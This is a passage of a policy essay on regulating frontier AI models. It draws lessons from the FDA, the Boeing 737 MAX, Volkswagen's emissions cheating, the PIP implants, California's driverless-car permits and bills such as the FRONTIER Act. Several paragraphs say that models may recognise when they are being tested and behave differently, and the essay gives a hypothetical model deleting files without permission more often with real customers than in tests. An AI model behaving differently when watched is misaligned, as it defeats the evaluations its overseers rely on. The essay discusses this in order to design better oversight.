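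This shows that a requirement for permission need not produce much evidence. A law could require a licence for every frontier model and still let developers get one by submitting a few benchmark results and a comparison with last year's model. The other devices may still be safe. The search could have missed unpublished studies, and accuracy may be a reasonable thing to test for a program that measures a heart on a scan.

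The FDA has also had to regulate software that makers keep improving. Ordinarily, a maker needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without another application.

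A plan for a program that detects bleeding might let its maker retrain it every three months on scans from new hospitals. Each version would have to find at least 92 per cent of the bleeds in a test set never used for training, and wrongly flag no more than 10 per cent of healthy scans. A version that passed could go straight to hospitals. Teaching the program to also detect tumours would fall outside the plan. The agency accepted its first such plans in 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), but they are still uncommon. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) cites a count of 30 plans among 295 AI devices cleared in 2025.

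Generative AI is harder to fit into this system. As of September, Mesko had found no authorised device that used it, although IntuitionLabs mentions a 2026 clearance for a triage program built on a foundation model, a large model with many uses. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA published a discussion paper on generative devices in August and received hundreds of comments. The agency stresses in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

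The US discussion paper suggests testing medical devices that use generative AI somewhat as medical schools test doctors. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency thinks it impractical to test every input a device might meet. It would first use benchmarks to check a device's medical knowledge and safety, then seek to confirm the results in realistic conditions. One method is "shadow deployment", in which the device typically works on real cases without affecting anyone's treatment.

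The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it. Lenz also objects that the FDA's paper does not explain how makers should set the standard for a device whose answers vary.

### How far the comparison holds

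The FDA evaluates a medicine for a defined use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults. M has too many uses, from writing poems and contracts to writing computer viruses, for a regulator to weigh the benefits and risks of each. When a medical device contains a foundation model, the FDA avoids this problem by evaluating the finished device and leaving disclosure about the model voluntary. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) points out that even then, a conversation can drift from giving information to telling a patient what to do. A regulator of M could instead define a few uses that it wants to prevent, such as help with nerve agents. It could then certify that M passed tests for those dangers, but the results would not justify certifying M as safe.

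Drug trials also have measurable end points, such as the number of heart attacks in each group of patients. Nobody can run a trial that counts catastrophes, so AI testers have to measure substitutes, such as whether M helps a volunteer with a harmless laboratory task. Medicine uses substitutes too, and they can mislead. The FDA approved Makena because one trial found fewer early births, which it took as a sign that babies would be healthier, but the larger trial did not confirm either benefit. Approval based on a substitute makes sense only if there is a duty to keep checking and a quick way to reverse the decision, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

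Patients take the same drug that the FDA approved, because a manufacturer cannot quietly change its ingredients. M, by contrast, may get new tools, filters or training every few weeks. A device maker that builds on M might not know about a change, and Covington reports that the FDA has asked how makers could detect one. A single approval before release would therefore become less informative about M with each update.

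Reactor engineers know many of the ways in which a pipe or a pump can fail. Nobody can produce a similar list for an advanced AI model by inspecting its weights, so a figure such as "one catastrophe in 10,000 years" would mostly be a guess. Not knowing how something works need not rule out approval. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without fully understanding how they work, because they could see what happened to patients. But good test results are weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a drug, because some models seem to recognise when they are being tested, and attackers can search for requests that the testers never tried.

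The main reason not to copy the FDA's deadlines is that AI changes quickly. A ten-month review is short compared with the decade or more it often takes to develop a drug, and a reactor may run for 40 years or longer once licensed. If M waited ten months for approval, an open-weight model might match its cyber skills before the review ended. A 30-day review would avoid this but leave no time for anything like a phase 3 trial.

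AI also differs from medicines in who gets hurt. A patient who takes a drug usually gets both the benefits and the side effects, and a doctor can stop the treatment. Many of the people M might harm never chose to use it. In this respect AI is closer to nuclear power, which also endangers the neighbours, so the argument for requiring official permission is stronger than it is for a medicine that mostly endangers the person taking it. The argument is strongest for dangers that could spread to many people before anyone noticed. Surgeons can stop using a hip implant design when an unusual number fail, but the first sign of an engineered virus might come too late to contain it.

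Several parts of these regimes could still work for frontier models. A regulator could require the developer to prove its claims about specific dangers, as a drug company must. It could give permission in stages, starting with the developer's staff and a few outside partners and widening access as the evidence improved. For an agent, shadow deployment could mean letting it plan real tasks while the developer blocked its actions. Regulators could use resident inspectors and compulsory fees without a special theory of how models fail. Clearance by similarity and a numerical target for the overall risk of disaster both transfer badly.

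Change control plans may be the most useful of these tools. If M's developer updated it every month and each update needed a 30-day review, M would be under review for 360 days a year. A plan could let the developer fix errors and strengthen filters without a new review, provided it ran agreed tests first. Adding a tool that let M act on live websites would still need a new review. The plan would have to limit increases in capability as well as set minimum safety standards. If an update did much better than the previous version on a simulated cyber-attack, as the second version of Mythos Preview seemed to, the developer would have to submit M for a new review before giving anyone access to the update.

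## What aircraft, cars and European product marking show about delegated testing

The FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission judge a company's evidence themselves before anyone may use the product. With aircraft, cars and most goods sold in Europe, the maker or a private firm it pays does much of the judging. Frontier AI testing already works more like this, because most of the experts work for the developers. Delegated testing has a good record in some industries, but a few well-documented failures show which tasks an authority must do itself.

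### How the FAA delegates its work

An American airliner needs three kinds of approval, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the air travel blog View from the Wing. A type certificate confirms that the design meets the rules, and a production certificate confirms that the factory can build that design repeatedly. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly.

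The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. An engineer in Boeing's authorised unit might examine a colleague's wing design and decide, as the FAA's representative, whether it meets the FAA's standards. Boeing pays her salary, and the FAA audits the unit. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, says that the FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years and that company employees often do over 90 per cent of it.

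The FAA had little choice but to delegate, because it had roughly 400 certification engineers while Boeing had 40,000 or more engineers, according to the blog. The FAA intended to delegate low-risk or well-understood designs and review new and safety-critical features itself. For years the results looked excellent. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating more than 10 million flights a year.

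### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner from the 1960s, with larger engines that made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air, so a false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

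In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the aircraft to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91, so Boeing's share had risen from 32 to 87 per cent. The committee's investigators found several things that Boeing's people knew and the FAA seems not to have known:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.
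- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. One of the FAA's representatives agreed to the plan.
- In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a stronger version of MCAS for low speeds. Hours later, at Boeing's request, the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the stronger version until after the first crash.

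A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. False sensor readings had set off MCAS both times. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, by which time China, the EU and Canada had done so.

Much of this broke no rule. Boeing had no legal duty to share the simulator result, and the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. If a rule lists the documents a company must hand over, the company can withhold a bad result that the rule's writers did not anticipate. M's developer could do the same with a bad result from an experiment that no law or code mentioned.

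The FAA was also poorly placed to decide what to delegate. An international panel of regulators found that the FAA had too few specialists on the project and that they knew too little about MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2019). As a result, the panel concluded, the FAA could not properly assess Boeing's proposals for certifying the system, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). An agency must be able to judge for itself which tasks are low-risk before it can safely delegate them.

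Pressure from Boeing made it harder for its employees who represented the FAA to speak openly. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. But keeping every task inside the FAA would not have removed the pressure. The committee describes cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers. The Senate Commerce Committee later found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions that the FAA itself ran while the aircraft was waiting to return to service.

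Fines had done little to change Boeing's behaviour. In 2015 the company settled a group of earlier safety cases for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. The initial payment was about 0.015 per cent of its gross profits over the years of those violations, which were more than $80 billion.

### The 2020 reform and the missing bolts

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021) notes that the House investigation led to a bipartisan law, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each person who acts for it inside a company, and it can fine managers who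 pressure them. It also cannot delegate certification of a new critical feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

The law could not prevent every failure. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing had delivered the aircraft only two months earlier, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024). Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. The FAA had taken back the issuing of final certificates for the MAX in 2019, so a government inspector had signed for this aircraft. But an inspector checking the finished aircraft could not see bolts behind a cabin wall. A government test of M just before release could similarly miss a fault that someone watching the training would have noticed.

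The FAA reacted much faster this time. Its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* records that it grounded 171 aircraft the next day and also stopped Boeing from expanding production. Fortune (2025) reports that the FAA sought $3.1 million in fines for this and other alleged violations, but the limit on production probably worried Boeing more.

From September 2025, FAA inspectors and Boeing inspectors issued certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reports that the two groups' findings on production quality were comparable over eight months, and it let Boeing resume issuing all the certificates in July 2026. An AI authority could similarly repeat the developer's tests on every second update of M.

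The FAA's result has limits, though. Boeing knew which weeks counted as its own, and the announcement gives no figures. The experiment also compared inspections of finished aircraft, so it provides little evidence about whether Boeing can be trusted to judge a new design. Still, it gave the FAA a better basis for a decision than it had in 2023, when, according to the blog, the inspector general found that officials had tried to give the job back without objective criteria.

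### Cars that makers certify and cars that authorities approve

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards and can sell them without government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later buys some of the cars and tests whether they meet the standards. It also runs a separate crash-test programme in which, according to the Associated Press, it drives cars carrying dummies into walls and publishes the data. A car with a poor rating stays on sale, but buyers can choose another.

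This arrangement depends on finding faults quickly. Makers must report a safety defect within five working days of deciding that one exists, and send NHTSA regular data on deaths, injuries and warranty claims. Owners can also complain directly to NHTSA. If NHTSA concludes that a car is defective, it can order a recall, and the maker must repair the car for free.

Reports are useful only to officials who understand them. General Motors sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Some of its engineers knew of the fault about ten years before the recall in 2014, and the company's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA staff considered an investigation in 2007, when they had evidence that airbags were failing to open, but they did not understand that the switch's position could disable the airbags.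 The FAA also had difficulty understanding MCAS, although it had approved the aircraft in advance.

In the European Union, a carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a new model of car. It takes sample vehicles to a technical service, often a private company, which runs the required tests or watches the carmaker run them. A national authority then approves the type, and the carmaker can sell matching cars in every member state. The carmaker pays for the tests and can choose which country to apply in, so it can look for a lenient one.

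It is hard to say which system works better. Road deaths per head are more than twice as high in the United States as in the EU, but Americans drive further, and speed, alcohol and road design also affect the death rate.

Car recalls also suggest what recalling an AI model might involve. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot software did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road. Tesla sent the fix over the internet. By April 2024 NHTSA had opened an investigation into whether the update was good enough, partly because of further crashes. M's developer could update its filters just as quickly, and an authority would similarly need evidence from real use to check that the fix had worked.

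### A car that recognised the test

Approval before sale did not stop Volkswagen from cheating on diesel emissions. American cars need no government approval for crash safety, but the Environmental Protection Agency must approve their emissions. Both the American and European authorities had approved Volkswagen's diesels. They tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. The cars' software used signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect when a test was under way. It turned the pollution controls fully on during tests and turned them down on the road.

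The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, exposed the fraud while trying to show Europeans that diesels built to strict American standards were clean. It hired researchers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads in 2013. Of the two Volkswagens, one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

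California's regulator repeated the tests in its own laboratory and on the road. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled some cars, but the excess emissions remained. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its models for the next year without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. Europe added a test on real roads in 2017.

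Outsiders could discover the fraud because anyone can rent a car and measure its exhaust. With a hosted model, they can test the public version but cannot see what it does for other customers, since the developer holds those logs. A regulator with the logs could compare behavior in tests with behavior in real use, as was done with Volkswagen. Suppose M deletes files without permission in 10 of 10,000 test tasks, but in 80 of 10,000 similar tasks for real customers. A gap that large could not plausibly be due to chance, so the regulator would know that the tests were misleading.

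Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software deliberately, and the law already banned it. A model may learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it to. A ban on deliberate cheating would therefore not be enough, and investigators who searched the developer's code and emails might find nothing wrong.

### The CE mark and the PIP implants

A CE mark on a toy or a kettle is the maker's own declaration that it meets European law, and for most products no outsider checks this before sale. National market surveillance authorities can later demand the maker's technical file, test products from shops and order dangerous ones off the market. Riskier products, including some high-risk AI systems, must be assessed by a notified body, an outside organisation that the maker chooses and pays.

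Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, deceived its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland. PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved file. TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system for more than ten years, but it announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. French officials found the silicone when they inspected the factory in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 women around the world had the implants.

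A surprise visit would probably have ended the fraud much earlier. If the wrong silicone was on the premises nine days in ten, a single visit on a random day had a 90 per cent chance of taking place while it was there. The auditors could also have compared PIP's purchases of medical gel with the number of implants it sold, or cut open an implant from a hospital's stock. But in 2017 the EU's highest court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records unless they had evidence that something was wrong.

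Suing the auditor was slow. A French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light. PIP had gone bankrupt, so patients had little to gain from suing the company.

The EU's new medical device rules, which took effect in May 2021, require more clinical evidence and a surprise audit at least every five years. They also made notified bodies reapply for designation, under stricter supervision. More than 50 had worked under the old rules, but only about 20 had the new designation when the new rules took effect.

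This created a long queue. By October 2022, makers had submitted about 8,100 applications and the notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates, while some 23,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. Even if the bodies had issued all 2,000 in the 17 months since the rules took effect, replacing the other 21,000 would have taken about 15 years at that pace. Doctors warned that makers would stop selling some devices for children because recertifying them was not worth the cost. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

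The stricter rules were reasonable, but lawmakers had raised the demand for assessments while cutting the number of assessors. Laws that require AI audits could cause a similar shortage, which is a good reason for the FRONTIER Act's rule that the duty to hire an evaluator begins only after at least one evaluator has a licence.

### Which safeguards AI regulators have

Delegation worked best where the authority could still find out some of what the maker had not told it, and could act on what it found. The table shows how far authorities can do both for frontier models as of 4 December 2026. The US column covers federal bodies unless otherwise noted.

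| Condition | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff in government | Few, at CAISSI | More than 100, at AISI | Too few at the AI Office, according to Lawfare |
| Unannounced checks | No | No | No right to search a developer's premises |
| Access to raw data | By agreement | By agreement | AI Office can demand documents and model access |
| Incident reports | Voluntary; compulsory in California | Voluntary | Compulsory for models with systemic risk |
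| Liability | Ordinary lawsuits, with few precedents | Ordinary lawsuits; product law may not cover software | New product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December, cover software |
| Power to ground or recall | No law written for models; export controls used in June | No | Yes |

The MCAS and ignition switch cases show that legal powers are not much use without technical staff. A British regulator with the AI Office's powers would come closest to the conditions that made delegation work elsewhere, although it would still lack surprise checks.

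Those checks would be fairly cheap for AI because an inspector would not need to travel to the developer's office. The regulator could pick a date at random and give M's developer a few hours to send the complete logs of every agent it ran that day. Without knowing the date in advance, the developer would find it much harder to prepare a clean set. The logs would have to come from a system that staff could not edit, or the developer could delete the worst runs before sending them.

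Access to raw data should include results that nobody requested. The Boeing simulator test suggests that a developer should have to report any experiment that contradicts a claim in its safety case, even if no code required the experiment. The developer should have to give these results to private evaluators too.

The PIP case suggests that a law making careless evaluators liable should also require them to carry insurance, so that victims' compensation does not depend on finding a company that can still pay.

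The power to order a product out of service matters even if an authority seldom uses it. A hosted model is easier to take out of service than an aircraft, because one company can switch it off for every customer. But the authority needs evidence to act quickly, and in 2019 the FAA hesitated while other countries grounded the Boeing 737 MAX.

The FAA's original principle, that officials should delegate familiar work and keep what is new, is still good, even though the agency failed to follow it. Under this principle, M's developer could run routine checks, such as whether a filter still blocks a list of known dangerous requests, and officials would repeat a sample. Officials would run the tests of new capabilities and of how M behaves when it acts alone. They would do a much larger share of the work than the FAA does, because much of what a regulator needs to know about a frontier model has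 no agreed standard yet. An authorised engineer at Boeing can compare most of an aircraft with detailed standards that the industry has refined over decades.

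## Whether states and regions should regulate as well as nations

National governments can also share the work with states and regions. In the United States this has happened by default, because California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers and Congress has not. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety advocacy group, calls state lawmakers a "backstop" when Congress stalls, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

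States can also try different rules. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that driverless trucks advanced significantly in Texas while California effectively barred them. California has since opened its roads to them on strict conditions. National lawmakers can also adopt good state rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that a June 2026 draft federal bill took many of its safety provisions from state laws.

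The case against state regulation is strongest for tests of the model itself, because M gives the same advice about nerve agents in every state. If ten states each hired six people to review it, the 60 evaluators would cost about $27 million a year at IFP's rates, as much as the president requested for the whole federal centre. They would mostly repeat one another's work, and few would have the clearances to use classified knowledge. If each state also had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly holding up a safe model, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one did.

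Conflicting duties are probably a smaller problem than companies suggest. A developer that must report an incident within 15 days in one state and 72 hours in another can send both reports within 72 hours. A real conflict would arise if one state required the developer to publish a test result and another required it to keep the result secret.

### How California licenses driverless cars

American states have long licensed drivers, while the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles. When software began driving cars, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) treated it somewhat like a new driver and required permits. The federal regulator, NHTSA, only encourages companies to publish a safety assessment, which does not need its approval.

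California's DMV adopted its current rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that a company must test its vehicles first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to use them commercially. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for a car and 500,000 for a heavy truck. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that the company must show it can pay damages and must submit a "safety case", a document that explains how the vehicle works and gives evidence on at least 14 safety topics. The DMV evaluates the evidence itself and can bring in outside experts.

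Before granting a commercial permit, the DMV must notify the public and be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The rules do not define "unreasonable risk". Seven kinds of later change, such as operating on different days, require a modified permit, which means more mileage and paperwork.

A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi-like services. The commission issues separate permits for pilot and commercial services, with and without a driver, and a company needs the matching DMV permit first. Under the programmes the commission set up in 2018 and 2020, only commercial services could charge fares.

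The required mileage, like a drug trial, can miss rare harms. American drivers kill about one person per 80 million miles, so a car ten times as deadly would still have about a 99 per cent chance of completing 100,000 miles without a death. The DMV therefore depends on companies' reports from the road, which must cover collisions, system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck, as well as miles driven, so officials can calculate rates. Since July, police have also been able to send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond.

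### What happened to Cruise and Waymo

San Francisco's fire and transport officials objected that driverless cars got in the way of emergency crews. In August 2023 California's utilities commission nevertheless let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's DMV got Cruise to halve its fleet.

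On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that another government agency had told it about the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial use, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

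Prior approval had not prevented the accident, but the permits let the DMV quickly take the cars off the road. The case also supports involving two levels of government, since a company would have to mislead both.

The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict the size of a fleet or where, how fast and in what weather it operates. In November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after three cars entered a closed construction zone and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction zone. Waymo could keep driving on city streets, so the DMV removed the immediate danger without shutting down the service.

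A state could use similar staged permits for an AI system that runs a local clinic or water plant, but they would work less well for M itself. The DMV can keep a car off a particular freeway, and police can see what the car does on the road. M runs in a distant data centre, where California officials would have no comparable way to watch it.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Their main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them.

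In California, incident reports and the confidential summaries of risks from internal use go to the Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with fires and earthquakes. In New York, they go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Each state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

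Under both acts, the developer decides which tests to run and how much risk to accept, and neither state's office examines or approves the model before release. But a developer that promises a test in its framework and then skips it breaks the law, so the acts make some voluntary promises enforceable. New York's legislature first passed a stronger version, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's.

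### What the FRONTIER Act would take over

Congress can displace state laws with a federal one, which lawyers call pre-emption. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The bill would require licensed evaluators for the very largest developers. It would also require a yearly audit of any frontier developer that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own framework.

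States would help enforce the federal rules without writing them. Every frontier developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary of commerce, and state attorneys general could ask to receive these reports. The attorneys general could also sue for up to $1 million a day per violation, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would pause theirs.

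The commerce secretary's power to suspend a model in an emergency would extend to one that only the developer's staff used. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets out two stages:

1. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent, and can ask for a hearing at which the secretary must justify the order.
2. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only on new findings, and the developer can challenge it in a federal court in Washington.

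Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. No other federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit would prevent some private letters like the one Anthropic received in June, but officials might avoid it by giving a different reason, such as use by a foreign army.

Section 9 would stop states and cities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and evaluations, or incident reports. A state could not require M's developer to submit M for testing, because that would be an outside evaluation. It could still regulate how people and companies use AI, protect children, and apply general laws that do not single out AI developers.

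The word "new" leaves it unclear whether existing state laws would survive. The sponsors seem to think they would not, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law as the kind of statute the clause is aimed at. Developers would have at least a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors, but section 9 does not delay the limits on states, so California might have to stop enforcing its framework rule months before the federal one began. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* raises the related concern that the bill does little to set up the office that would take over.

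### The proposal for a federal floor

Federal pre-emption of state AI laws has opponents in both parties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that President Trump then signed an order in December that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The Republican representative Chip Roy has called pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

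On 19 November 2026 Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's leading Democratic sponsor, proposed replacing the ban on new state duties with a federal minimum, which would displace weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Trahan has not released the full text, and Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on.

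A 72-hour federal deadline for incident reports would override California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require reports within 24 hours. Other laws would be harder to compare. For example, Illinois's audit law covers some companies that the federal bill would not, but gives auditors less access to staff. The bill should specify whether to compare whole laws or single provisions, because otherwise a court would have to decide.

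The technology industry wants one set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that pre-emption would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general. States enacted 131 such laws in 2025, but only a few regulate frontier developers, so even a complete national rule on catastrophic risk would leave most of them in place.

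The argument for a floor is stronger while there is no working federal regulator. A ceiling would make more sense once a federal office had tested several models and published its results, because states would then have less to add. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress.

### What cities can do

Cities are poorly placed to regulate developers, and SB 53 bars Californian cities from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Cities have more influence as customers. A city that wants software built on M to sort emergency calls could test it on last year's calls before signing and compare the results with the dispatchers' decisions. The contract could require the supplier to keep logs, report failures and warn the city before switching to a new version of M, and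 could let the city suspend the service. The FRONTIER Act expressly protects rules on what state governments buy and use but does not mention cities' purchases, which Congress could easily add.

Local officials also see failures first. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that Waymo cars blocked intersections during a San Francisco blackout and that the fire department repeatedly complained about driverless cars entering emergency zones. California still does not let the city license the cars, but local emergency officials can now declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. A city that used AI agents in its water system would want similar power to disconnect them.

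Many local governments also decide whether a developer can build a data centre. In November, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. Planning officials can reasonably judge a data centre's noise and its use of water and electricity, but they have no way to judge whether a model trained there could help someone make a weapon.

### A division of tasks

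A workable division would leave testing of the model to the national government. One federal body would test for dangerous capabilities, with classified help where necessary, and only national officials could order the model off the market nationwide. States would give up their own pre-release tests, even if federal rules set only minimum standards. In return, the federal body would share its findings and incident reports with them.

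States would regulate uses within their borders, such as driving, hiring and medical care, and could require permits for the risky ones. Their attorneys general would help enforce the federal duties. The EU already divides the work similarly between the Commission and national authorities. In China, provincial offices take part in approval by reviewing filings before the national regulator does. This approach would suit the United States less, because a developer would face different reviewers in each state.

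Industry could defend this division because M would face one test and one reporting form. Supporters of state action could also defend it if state disclosure and reporting duties stayed in force until the federal duties took effect and the office responsible for them had staff. SB 53 already lets California's emergency office accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule. Congress could extend that approach to audits and safety frameworks, and let the state duties resume if the federal office stopped doing its job.
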